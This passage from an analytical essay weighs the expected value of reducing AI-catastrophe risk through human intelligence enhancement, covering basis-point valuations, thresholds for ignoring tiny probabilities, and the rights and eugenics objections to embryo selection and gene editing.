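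The best estimate of 2 is still reasonable. Somebody who can't decide between 50% and 70% should average −5 and 9, which also gives 2. But this doesn't mean we know that enhancement helps a little. In this example, it either lowers the risk by 30 basis points or raises it by 40. A supporter who says that the effect is small but surely positive has to show that a backfire is very unlikely or very mild, and nobody has shown either. TsviBT himself says only that enhancement is likely to be quite helpful and that he isn't sure.

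When it is this uncertain whether enhancement would lower or raise the risk, finding out can be worth more than the programme itself. If people could learn the answer in advance, and go ahead only if enhancement would help, they would have a 60% chance of a 30-basis-point reduction, or an expected reduction of 18 basis points. Even a study that was right only 80% of the time would raise the expected reduction from 2 basis points to 11.2. Researchers can't yet observe strongly enhanced adults, but they could compare how often very intelligent people go into AI development and into safety. TsviBT would like somebody to find out why AI researchers pursue AGI and what would make them stop, but says he has no time to do it himself.

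Waiting for the results would use up some of the years that enhancement is supposed to save, and companies will keep selling embryo selection in the meantime. Supporters could also try to improve the odds directly, for instance by making sure enhanced children grow up among people who take the danger seriously. In the example, raising the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 70% would increase the expected benefit from 2 basis points to 9.

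## What is a basis point of risk reduction worth?

About 8.3 billion people are alive today. If an AI catastrophe would kill them all, lowering its probability by one basis point saves 830,000 lives in expectation, roughly the population of San Francisco. That figure is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The reduction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody.

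At that rate, the 11 basis points from having a strong enhancement method five years sooner are worth about 9 million lives. Even a net benefit of two basis points is worth 1.7 million. (Whether expected lives can outweigh somebody's rights is a separate question.)

The figure of 830,000 assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone, although a permanent loss of humanity's prospects could leave many people alive. It also assumes that nobody would have died of something else first, and it counts a ninety-year-old's life the same as a baby's.

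The date of the catastrophe matters more. In the model behind the 11 basis points, the average plan finishes in 2076 instead of 2081, so the catastrophe it prevents would come between those years. Most of the people saved would be people who are not yet born. If two in five of the people alive today are still living then, a basis point saves about 330,000 of them, and a larger number requires counting people who don't exist yet. The population may also be larger by then. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) assumes a future population of 11 billion, which would make a basis point worth 1.1 million lives, though it mentions signs that the population may decline instead.

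### Adding the generations after that

Extinction would also prevent every later generation from being born. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this loss is far greater than the deaths themselves. On his most cautious assumptions, lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. A reduction of one basis point is ten thousand times larger, so it would be worth as much as saving a trillion lives.

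In his bolder example, Bostrom supposes that a technologically mature civilisation could support 10⁵² lives, mostly as computer emulations of human minds. He gives this figure only a 1% chance of being right, but still concludes that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion people. Grilo (2024), in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, points out that the multiplication is wrong and the result should be ten billion times larger, though the original result was already so large that the error doesn't change the conclusion.

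The argument works only if the future is good on balance and if creating additional happy people counts as a benefit, which many people deny. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and still doubts the conclusion. He argues against combining Bostrom's view with the belief that existential risk is high.

He starts with a simple model. Each century of human existence has the same value *v*, and in each century there is the same probability *r* that humanity goes extinct. The chance of getting through the first *i* centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, and adding up the value of all of them gives

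Value of the future = v(1 − r) / r

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody lowers the risk in the present century from *r* to *r* − *d* and leaves later centuries alone. Surviving this century gains us the century itself and the future after it, which together are worth *v*/*r*. The benefit is therefore

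Gain = d × v / r

For one basis point, *d* is 0.0001. If the risk is 20% per century, the gain is 0.0005 of a century, or about 18 days of human existence. If the risk is 0.2% per century, the gain is five years. Someone who thinks humanity is in great danger should therefore put a lower value on each basis point, because even if humanity survives this century, it will probably be destroyed in one of the next few.

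Thorstad then changes the model to try to support Bostrom's conclusion. If risk stays high, letting the value of each century grow helps only a little. Lowering the risk in every future century also helps less than one might expect. Permanently cutting it from 20% to 18% per century adds only five ninths of the value of one century.

A "time of perils", in which the risk is high for a while and then falls to a very low level, makes a large difference to the value of reducing risk. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend and the other for a year, and both can expect long, happy lives if they survive it. The first should do a great deal to get through the weekend safely, but the second will almost certainly die whatever precautions they take.

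The next table converts these cases into lives, using Thorstad's formulas and Kosonen's assumption of 11 billion people who each live 80 years, or 13.75 billion lives per century.

| Who counts, and how risky the future is | Expected lives per basis point |
|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 830,000 |
| All generations, 20% risk in every century | 6.9 million |
| 20% risk for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 27 million |
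| 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.1% | 1.1 billion |
| 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.01% | 11 billion |
| Bostrom's cautious assumptions | 1 trillion |

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is poorly supported. If new technology makes the present dangerous, later technology could make the future even more dangerous. He doubts that humanity will become wise enough to reduce the risk by the huge factor the argument requires. But he leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI would end the dangerous period by managing all the other risks, as many people who worry about AI hope it will.

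The value of a basis point therefore depends on how enhancement prevents the catastrophe. Enhanced researchers who solve alignment might leave humanity with a powerful AI that keeps it safe for a very long time. If they only help maintain a ban on AGI, the danger will return every year, and a catastrophe that the ban prevents in 2078 may happen in 2120 instead.

Grilo similarly worries that preventing extinction in the near future may mostly shift probability to outcomes that are only slightly better, such as extinction a little later, just as a pen that disappears from a desk for ten minutes is much more likely to be elsewhere in the house than on another continent. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that preventing a death usually adds a lot to a person's life expectancy, even if the danger lasts only a moment. Which of them is right about AI again depends on whether the danger is a single crisis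 or permanent.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly sure whether humanity will last a billion years. Someone who is 90% confident in a permanent 20% risk, and gives 10% to a two-century time of perils followed by a 0.1% risk, should value a basis point at about 116 million lives. Thorstad's argument therefore lowers Bostrom's trillion lives by a factor of thousands, but most of the remaining value comes from the possibility that Thorstad is wrong.

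### A case that needs no distant future

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death when they decide whether to build a safer road. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the same method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the value of future generations, because doing so would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people alive now for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that.

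They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so their basis points are not quite the same as those for extinction. They estimate that a package of measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years, including better vaccines, arms control and AI safety research, would lower the risk in that decade by at least ten basis points. The calculation for the United States then has four steps:

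- With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9.
- Ten basis points therefore save at least 0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million, or about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- The lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses for saving one life in expectation is $7 million, which makes the total $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and loses 7% of its value for each year of waiting, it is worth $646 billion today.

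The benefit is well above the cost even on these cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley's best estimate is a reduction of 50 basis points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. They calculate that about 80% of the life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to Americans who are already alive.

Enhancement does worse by this method because its benefits arrive late. Eliminating one basis point of extinction risk 50 years from now would save 33,000 Americans in expectation, worth $231 billion at $7 million each. Discounted to the present, that is $7.8 billion at 7% a year, or $53 billion at 3%. Most of the beneficiaries would also be people not yet born, so the appeal to the interests of the living is much weaker.

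Still, $7.8 billion is a lot for one basis point. If a government could bring enhancement forward by five years for $10 billion, and the estimate of 11 basis points were right, the programme would easily pass the cost-benefit test, but so would many other programmes.

### What a basis point costs elsewhere

A charity that distributes mosquito nets saves a life for a little over $4,000, according to the estimate Kosonen uses. Saving 830,000 people would therefore cost about $3.3 billion, if the charity could save that many at the same price. A donor who cares only about people alive today should pay no more than $3.3 billion for a basis point of risk reduction.

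Laura Duffy's 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities makes a more careful comparison. Duffy counts everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years but no one after that, and assumes the population stays roughly as it is. For a risk-neutral donor, who cares only about expected value, a project that lowers existential risk by 1.5 basis points per billion dollars (about $670 million per basis point) is about ten times as good as the Against Malaria Foundation. The two are about equally good if the project costs nearly $7 billion per basis point.

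Enhancement would do somewhat worse than these figures imply, because preventing a catastrophe 50 years from now saves only what remains of Duffy's period. This makes the benefit between a quarter and two fifths smaller.

| Source | Reduction in risk | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| Grilo, median minimum that funders would accept | 2.17 basis points per $1 billion | $460 million |
| Rethink Priorities, ten times as good as malaria charity | 1.5 per $1 billion | $670 million |
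| Shulman and Thornley, best estimate | 50 for $400 billion | $8 billion |
| Kosonen, AI safety research | at least 0.1 per $1 billion | at most $10 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious estimate | at least 10 for $400 billion | at most $40 billion |

The figures from Grilo and Rethink Priorities are standards a project should meet, whereas the others are estimates of what particular projects would achieve. None comes from measuring a change in existential risk, which nobody knows how to do.

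AI safety spending looks like poor value in Kosonen's estimate because she deliberately chose a very low baseline risk. She assumes a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years, and that a billion dollars would remove 1% of that risk. If the baseline is 20%, as in the estimate of 11 basis points for enhancement, the same billion dollars removes 20 basis points, at $50 million each.

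A comparison of enhancement with AI safety research has to use the same baseline risk of AI catastrophe for both. At a 20% baseline, accelerating enhancement by five years is a better buy than AI safety research if it costs less than $550 million. At 0.1%, the benefit of enhancement falls from 11 basis points to 0.055 and the benefit of AI safety research falls from 20 to 0.1, so the break-even price is still $550 million. Using 20% for enhancement and 0.1% for AI safety research would make enhancement look 200 times better than it is relative to AI safety research.

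The number of future people also cancels out when we compare ways of reducing risk. If a basis point is worth a trillion lives, it is worth that whether enhanced or ordinary researchers achieve it. As Cotton-Barratt told Grilo, people who take such numbers seriously will probably find that a great many actions have astronomical expected value. An estimate of nine million expected lives, or a million times that, is therefore no evidence that enhancement is the best use of the money. Its supporters have to show that it buys more basis points per dollar than the alternatives.

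At $670 million per basis point, the $4 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund might spend in its 2026 round has to reduce risk by only 0.006 basis points to be worthwhile. Bringing the whole field forward by one day would achieve this at a 5% hazard rate, while the 85/15 mixture of fast and slow AI progress would require three or four days. If possible harms cancel eight ninths of the benefit, as they did when 18 basis points shrank to 2, the grants have to bring the field forward by nine days in the first case or about a month in the second. The field is so small that $4 million could plausibly gain a month, though it could also gain nothing.

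The possible harms also matter to donors who are not risk-neutral. Duffy tested projects that, if they had any effect, had a 45% chance of raising the risk. All of them were worse than doing nothing for a donor even slightly averse to making no difference or causing harm. Enhancement is similar, with a 40% chance of backfiring in the earlier example. A donor who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world, such as extinction, has more reason to fund existential risk work over other causes, but only if the project is fairly likely to help.

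Counting benefits to animals changes the ranking again. Under Rethink Priorities' own estimates of how much chickens can feel, campaigns to get hens out of cages do more than five times as much good per dollar as a project that reduces risk by 1.5 basis points per billion dollars. Under much lower estimates, the campaigns do less than half as much good per dollar as that project.

### Is 1 in 10,000 small enough to ignore?

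The French naturalist Buffon thought that people should treat any chance of one basis point (1 in 10,000) or less as zero. In his 1777 essay, translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010), he used mortality tables to find that the odds were 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would survive the next 24 hours. A healthy man of that age doesn't worry about dying today. Buffon reasoned that since people fear death more than anything else, no hope or fear with so small a probability should affect them.

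His friend, the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, liked the approach but preferred 1 in 100,000. Bernoulli wrote that the tables include people who are already ill, and that these people certainly do worry. Condorcet later chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day. The contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion and thinks other people may, within reason, choose differently.

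The best reason to have some threshold is that maximizing expected value without one can lead to absurd choices. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promise is large enough, even a tiny chance that it is true makes paying worthwhile. Kosonen discusses a version in which a man in a pub says that the brewery also makes vaccines, that it can't pay its electricity bill, and that buying him a pint will save humanity from a deadly disease. Someone who accepts Bostrom's trillion lives per basis point and has no threshold may find it hard to refuse him.

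*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that people who work on a risk of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, are wrong to think they have fallen for Pascal's wager. Buffon's example of a 56-year-old shows why. If his chance of dying is 1 in 10,000 every day, his chance of dying within the year is about 3.5%. If he ignores the risk each day because it is below a threshold, he will never make a will.

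### One programme or 260 weeks

Enhancement has the same problem. Bringing it forward by five years lowers the risk by 11 basis points, or about 1 in 900, which is well above Buffon's threshold. But five years is about 260 weeks, and each week lowers the risk by only 0.04 basis points, or 1 in 250,000. Under Buffon's rule, 260 donors who could each pay for one week should all keep their money, even though a single donor who could pay for all five years should consider it.

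*summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* gives an example of Kosonen's in which an asteroid is heading for the Earth and there are 100,000 cheap rockets, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of deflecting it. Someone who considers the rockets one at a time will launch none, even though launching them all would give a better than 99% chance of survival.

Kosonen suggests that people in this position should ask whether the group as a whole has a reasonable chance of making a difference. A reader of the summary objected that someone who judges acts by their consequences should compare the options they have, and no single donor can choose what the other 259 do. It is also unclear which group to count. A donor to the Berkeley Genomics Project is one of its supporters, one of the funders of reprogenetics and one of the people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, and these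 groups may fall on different sides of the threshold.

One can also divide the catastrophe by time. A 20% risk spread evenly over the next 50 years is about a 1 in 2 million risk in any given hour. A person who treats each hour as a separate outcome, and ignores every outcome with a chance below 1 in 10,000, would ignore the entire 20%. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls such rules "inescapably partition-sensitive", meaning that the advice depends on how somebody describes the possibilities. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that a threshold either tells people to ignore things they obviously shouldn't, such as a person's certain death, or is too hard for real people to apply.

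A threshold could even make a harmful enhancement programme look beneficial. Suppose a small programme has a 1.1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe by helping to solve alignment. It also has a 0.9 in 10,000 chance of causing one by speeding up AI development, and another 0.9 in 10,000 chance of causing one by provoking an arms race. Overall, it raises the risk by 0.7 basis points. But each harm is below Buffon's threshold and the benefit is above it, so someone who follows his rule will ignore both harms, count the benefit and go ahead.

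One proposed repair to the idea, tail discounting, ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end. Dividing an outcome into hours then makes no difference, because the pieces stay in the same place in the ranking. Kosonen argues that extinction wouldn't be ignored either, since there is a reasonable chance of futures worse than extinction as well as better ones. But *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* acknowledges that a person who follows this rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

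Another proposal sorts cases by the donor's own effect: a catastrophe happens with or without the donation, no catastrophe happens either way, or the donation decides whether one happens. Kosonen estimates that $10,000 given to AI safety has a 1 in 10 billion chance of being decisive. A donor who ignores that chance should buy mosquito nets, which would save two or three people for the same money. This proposal comes closest to what people mean when they say their contribution won't make any difference. However, Kosonen shows that some versions of the rule can fail to prefer an option that is at least as good in every case and better in some, and that others can produce circular preferences.

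Giving up thresholds altogether also causes a problem. Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that any theory with consistent preferences must sometimes favor either giving up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous or refusing an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

Fortunately, most estimates for a whole enhancement programme are large enough to avoid this problem.

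| Estimate | Basis points | Chance of making the difference |
|---|---|---|
| TsviBT's guess for ten years sooner | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Five years sooner, 5% hazard rate | 11 | 1 in 900 |
| Five years sooner, 85/15 mixture | 3.2 | 1 in 3,000 |
| *Buffon's threshold* | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| *Bernoulli's threshold* | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One week sooner, 5% hazard rate | 0.04 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Five years sooner, about 21% hazard rate | 0.01 | 1 in a million |

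For somebody who expects AGI very soon, or who can pay for only a week, the chance of preventing a catastrophe is below Buffon's and Bernoulli's thresholds for ignoring small probabilities, but still billions of times above Monton's. That these chances are small is a weak reason to ignore them. A better reason for caution is that no one can tell a reduction of 0.04 basis points from zero, or from a slight increase in risk.

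## Whose rights could an enhancement programme override?

Whether enhancement overrides anyone's rights depends on how people use it. For example, a government can give pregnant women free folic acid, or it can fine those who refuse to take it. Both policies aim at healthier babies, but only the fine overrides the right to refuse.

| Policy | Who could complain | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Parents use enhancement if they want it | The future child, disabled people, unenhanced people | Living as somebody's design, an insult to people like them, falling behind |
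| The state pays for it and society expects it | All of these, and parents and women who would rather refuse | Stigma, and IVF that they did not really want |
| Clinics use new methods before anyone knows they are safe | The first children and the women who carry them | Injury in an experiment |
| The state makes it compulsory | Parents, and women above all | Loss of control over their families and bodies |

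### What parents may choose

TsviBT defends voluntary use in *The principle of genomic liberty*, which proposes that parents have a right to choose their children's genomes. Like freedom of speech, this is a right against interference, and it doesn't imply that every choice is a good one. TsviBT is undecided whether deaf parents act wrongly by choosing to have a deaf child, but he is sure the law should let them.

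The right has exceptions that would let a state ban genetic choices that are clearly very unsafe, remove a core part of human nature such as empathy, do extreme harm to other people, or leave a child permanently unable to tell others how he or she feels. The right most strongly protects parents who want no genetic intervention. TsviBT sees this protection as part of a bargain with people who find the technology abhorrent, for instance because it destroys embryos. If the technology comes anyway, they are at least guaranteed that nobody will force them to use it.

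A voluntary enhancement programme seems to override no adult's rights if everyone keeps to its terms, but the child has not agreed to any of it. Parents can choose whether to use enhancement. A woman who has IVF for this purpose has agreed to the hormone injections and to the surgery that collects her eggs. So has a woman who supplies eggs to another couple, as long as she understood the risks and could afford to refuse.

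### The child's open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children hold some adult rights in trust. A two-month-old baby can't walk yet, but anyone who cut off its legs would violate its future right to walk down the street. Feinberg thought that parents likewise must not close off important choices their child will have a right to make as an adult. He called this the child's right to an open future. Critics of cloning, genetic selection and genetic engineering often appeal to it, though *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child’s Right to an Open Future* describes considerable dispute over how these techniques would threaten it.

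Higher intelligence usually gives people more careers to choose from, so this objection is weak against IQ enhancement. It is much stronger against genes that would make a child unusually obedient. It could also apply to parents who wanted a clever child to work on AI alignment and left the child no other choice, although the fault would then lie in the upbringing.

Millum argues in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* that Feinberg never establishes this right. Feinberg's example of cutting off a baby's legs is already an assault on the baby, so we learn little from it about options that a child might lose later. Millum also argues that respecting autonomy means respecting what people decide now. If a friend lends you a pen today, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow, and a baby has not yet decided anything. Millum finds it more plausible that children have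 a right to a reasonable range of options, but says we can't work out from Feinberg's argument what that range includes. In a later paper, *No right to an open future*, he concludes that any justified claims of this kind rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

Parents could still wrong a child by choosing a personality that ruled out most good lives, but it is hard to name an interest of the child's that a few extra IQ points would harm.

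### Living as somebody else's design

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's objection applies even if the child has plenty of options. In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, he compares genetic choices with upbringing. Parents who push a child towards music have to do it by talking to the child, who can argue, refuse, and later come to terms with what they did. The child can't argue with a genetic programme, which Habermas calls "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". He fears that people who have one will no longer see themselves as the sole authors of their lives. He also thinks genetic design would damage equality, because the child can never change places with the designer.

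Habermas makes an exception for healing. A doctor who prevents a terrible disease can reasonably assume that the future patient would agree. He allows general goals such as a stronger immune system on the same grounds, but not enhancement to suit the parents' preferences. He admits that many children might adopt their parents' hopes, or shrug and say "so what?", but argues that parents can't know this in advance and that a child who objects can't undo the choice.

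Fenton, in *Liberal Eugenics & Human Nature*, replies that Habermas's argument needs a clear line between the natural and the manufactured, which modern medicine no longer lets us take for granted. Habermas's view also has awkward consequences for ordinary upbringing. According to a Metapsychology review of his book *The Future of Human Nature*, he accepts that if genetic choices are wrong because they close off a child's future, it is also wrong for parents to train a small child so intensively at tennis that the child is fit for nothing else.

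TsviBT answers him in *Genomic emancipation*. He sees no reason to prefer genes that come from chance and evolution, since neither is guided by the child's interests. He also thinks parents should have to tell their children which genes they chose, and that if the children as a generation condemned a choice, society should probably restrict it. That would protect later children but not the ones who complained. It would also be slow, because a child born in 2040 might not have a considered opinion until 2060.

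Habermas's objection is stronger when enhancement is meant as a defence against AI. He thinks the intention behind the choice is what matters to the child. Parents who hope for a bright, happy child want this for the child's own sake, whereas a movement that wants more alignment researchers has a use for the child in mind. TsviBT would protect parents who choose genes so that their child will contribute to science. Some children would be proud of that, but others might feel that they had been born to do a job.

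### Would the child otherwise exist?

Suppose a couple have ten embryos, choose the one with the highest IQ score, and their daughter grows up to resent it. If they had chosen another embryo, she would never have existed. Unless her life is not worth living, the choice has not made her worse off. This is the non-identity problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* ranks among the most challenging in population ethics.

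This reply is good against a daughter who complains of harm, but weaker against Habermas, whose complaint is about her relationship with her parents and doesn't require her to be worse off. By the same reasoning, her parents can't defend themselves by claiming to have raised her IQ, because they had a cleverer child instead of a different one.

Gene editing may differ from embryo selection because it alters an embryo that already exists. If the clinic would otherwise have transferred the same embryo unedited, presumably the same child would have been born. Editing can make that child better off, which is an advantage over selection, but a child injured by a faulty edit also has a straightforward complaint. This difference disappears if the parents used IVF only because editing was on offer, since they would otherwise have conceived naturally, almost certainly with a different egg and sperm.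 Iterated meiotic selection, the proposal to breed cells in a dish over several rounds, is also like embryo selection in this respect, because there is no earlier embryo that would otherwise have become the child.

### Disabled and unenhanced people

The non-identity argument does not address objections from people who are already alive. Disability-rights critics such as the bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, objected that prenatal selection leads parents to reject a possible child because of one trait, without regard to the rest of the person. People who live with that trait may reasonably take this as a judgement on them. Asch also argued that much of what makes disability hard comes from how society treats disabled people, which selection does nothing to change. Habermas similarly worries that choosing embryos, even to avoid severe disease, means deciding for others which lives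 are worth living. When selection is based on an IQ score, people with intellectual disabilities have the most reason to feel insulted.

Gurcan (2024), in *Moral equality and reprogenetic autonomy in the genomic era*, argues that parents' choices, within suitable limits, need not express anything demeaning. That seems right about what many parents mean. A couple can want a clever child without thinking less of anyone else, just as a woman who takes folic acid to prevent spina bifida isn't insulting people who have it. But folic acid protects the child she will have, whereas selection replaces one possible child with another.

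TsviBT proposes guaranteeing parents the right to pass on their own traits, so that no law can prevent deaf, blind or autistic people from having children like themselves. This doesn't help much when the parents don't share the trait. A group can also shrink through parents' choices, without any law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014), studies suggest that 80 to 90% of parents end the pregnancy after a prenatal diagnosis of certain disorders. The guarantee also excludes traits that would severely impair a parent's ability to make decisions, so it offers the least protection to some of the people whom selection for IQ might insult most.

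Unenhanced people have a different complaint, that they will fall behind. Nobody has a right to be free of cleverer competitors, and intelligence also benefits other people, as a cleverer doctor benefits patients. Height is more clearly a pure contest, because if all parents chose taller sons, none of the sons would gain an advantage. Enhancement could even reduce inequality. TsviBT imagines a couple whose child would have an expected IQ of 85 and who want to raise it to 95, though at today's prices they probably couldn't afford it. Unenhanced people therefore have a better case for demanding access than a ban.

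### Subsidies, pressure and eugenics

A subsidy would make access fairer, but it would also give the state a say in which children people have. TsviBT argues in *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* that a government can practise eugenics without coercing anyone, for example by paying only light-skinned people to have children. He thinks the old eugenicists' central mistake was to believe in a single list of traits that everyone's children should or shouldn't have. By that standard, it matters whether a subsidy covers any reasonable genetic choice or only high IQ. A programme to prevent an AI catastrophe would have a reason to pay only for IQ.

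The same essay warns that large benefits to society tend to make coercion look justified, because people weigh them against one person's autonomy. Few benefits could be larger than preventing human extinction. In the discussion of his 2026 post, TsviBT separates his own motive, mainly AI risk, from what he asks society to support. He wants to show that reprogenetics is good "on its own terms", even for people who don't believe in the danger from AI. This is a sensible precaution, but other supporters may not take it.

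Defenders of "liberal eugenics" say it differs from the old kind because individuals choose, the state stays neutral about what makes a good life, and the science is better. Critics doubt that these differences would last. The July newsletter of the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), a campaign group, includes an argument that heritable editing will serve eugenic goals even if nobody expressly designs it to. The commenter titotal similarly objects that inventors don't control how others use a technology.

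TsviBT accepts that he won't be in charge, and says society therefore needs to work out its position early. He wants a diverse liberal democracy to develop the technology first, and suggests an international rule against governments dictating their subjects' personalities. He would also oppose research on genetic scores for obedience. He points out that dictators could already force people to use IVF and embryo testing but, as far as he knows, don't, though he concedes that better technology would give them more reason to. Riccardo Zucco fears that democracies might then make some enhancements compulsory to compete.

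Titotal's objection means that a promise to keep the programme voluntary is only a prediction about what later governments will do, and estimates of enhancement's effects should include the chance that this prediction is wrong. The objection doesn't show that the first parents to use enhancement violate anyone's rights, any more than the first people to use the internet were responsible for state surveillance.

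Social pressure is harder to deal with than law. TsviBT's principle protects parents strongly against the state, but only weakly against other people's disapproval. He calls this stigma "soft eugenics" and proposes unbiased genetic counselling, privacy and rules against genetic discrimination. Zucco adds that children whose parents refused enhancement might blame them for it. Women would bear most of the physical burden of giving in to the pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a duty to use IVF would be especially demanding for them, because IVF is expensive and has a relatively low success rate.

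### The first children

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos to protect them from HIV. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) recounts that a court convicted him and he spent three years in prison. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argue against any births from edited embryos for at least ten years. Editing can leave some of a child's cells altered and others not, and can cause unintended changes that the child passes on to later generations. Smith and Hunt also see little medical need for embryo editing.

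An unsafe IQ enhancement is very hard to justify as a benefit to the family, mainly because the family does not need it. A dying patient may sensibly agree to try an unproven drug, but a healthy embryo has nothing to cure, and the parents could have an unedited child instead. The woman who carries the pregnancy can at least consent to the risk to herself.

TsviBT agrees that nobody should make a baby with a method that hasn't been shown to be safe, though he thinks this is no reason to stop research. His own rule would allow a state to ban what he hopes to achieve, at least for now, because his first example of a choice unsafe enough to ban is a trait far outside the human range. Probably nobody alive has the IQ he is aiming for, so parents couldn't look at the health of such people for reassurance that it is safe.

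He wants society to proceed in small steps and watch for problems. Suppose doctors raised IQ by 15 points at a time and observed each group of children for ten years before starting the next. Reaching his goal of 105 extra points would take seven groups, and the last would be born 60 years after the first. Someone who expects AGI well before then will be tempted to skip some of the waiting. On the earlier estimate that five years would reduce the risk by 11 basis points, each year saved would reduce it by about two.

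A reckless clinic might also use the non-identity problem as a defence. If a child created by iterated selection were born with a serious illness, the clinic could reply that the child would not otherwise have existed. Hardly anyone would accept this from a clinic that had skipped its animal tests. So it seems people can act wrongly in creating a child even if that child could not have had a better life.

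The law in 2026 mostly forbids such experiments. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, a 2020 survey of 96 countries, lists 75 that prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none that explicitly permits it. The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on medicine and human rights, has a ban that binds the 29 countries that have ratified it, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). China has made implanting edited embryos a crime, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. The United States has a de facto ban because a budget provision stops the Food and Drug Administration from spending money on applications. Reardon (2015) describes the original proposal in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*.

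Embryo selection is much less restricted, at least in the United States, where no federal law limits the traits parents may select for. British law lets clinics test embryos only for serious medical conditions.

### Compulsion

With present methods, a state that required everybody to use enhancement would have to forbid natural conception and make women undergo injections and surgery. A weaker rule could apply only to couples who already use IVF and require them to transfer the highest-scoring embryo. That would spare women additional surgery but still take the choice of embryo away from couples.

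Even people who think parents ought to use the technology usually oppose forcing them to. Savulescu argues that couples have a significant moral reason to select the child who can expect the best life. TsviBT agrees, but doesn't want it to be a law, because people disagree about what a good life is. He calls state compulsion an "egregious violation" of genomic liberty. Habermas, who disagrees with him about most other things, also thinks that even a democratic vote couldn't legitimately bind citizens to shared genetic goals beyond preventing evils that everyone recognises.

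The hardest case for TsviBT is a child who would suffer and never be able to tell anyone. He considers letting the state require parents to prevent this, but says he doesn't know what to think and suggests that perhaps even here parents should keep the right to refuse. If the child's welfare might not justify compulsion in that case, a gain of a few IQ points certainly doesn't.

### Which policies need a catastrophe to justify them?

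Voluntary use of reasonably safe methods can be justified by its benefits to families. TsviBT notes in the *FAQ* that almost the same technology can lower disease risk and raise intelligence, and that more parents want it for lowering disease risk. The case for allowing voluntary use would be just as strong if enhancement had no effect on AI risk. Habermas and the disability-rights critics give good reasons for setting limits, telling children what their parents chose, and supporting disabled people properly. Anyone who thinks the critics' arguments justify banning voluntary enhancement would need some larger benefit to change their mind.

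A general subsidy can also be justified by its benefits to families, as public funding for ordinary IVF is. If the state pays only for enhancement aimed at high IQ because it wants more alignment researchers, it needs the argument from AI, mainly to show that the money is well spent. The more a programme pressures people to take part, the stronger the justification it needs, up to the point where they can no longer realistically refuse.

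Early use on healthy embryos and compulsory enhancement are the policies whose justification depends on the risk of AI catastrophe. Neither benefits the people it puts at risk, or whose rights it overrides, enough to justify what it does to them, so the case for it has to rest on the benefit to everyone else.

That argument could also justify banning enhancement. TsviBT allows states to restrict genetic choices that do extreme harm to others. A government that would make enhancement compulsory to lower the risk of extinction by a few basis points would have an equally good reason to ban parents from using it if it turned out to raise the risk by the same amount.

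## Do arguments for compulsory enhancement survive if prevention is only partial?

Philosophers have argued most fully for compulsory enhancement of people's morals rather than their intelligence. Moral bioenhancement means changing people's motives biologically, for instance with a drug or a genetic change that makes them care more about strangers. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Persson and Savulescu feared that cleverer people would build deadlier weapons, and proposed moral bioenhancement as the remedy.

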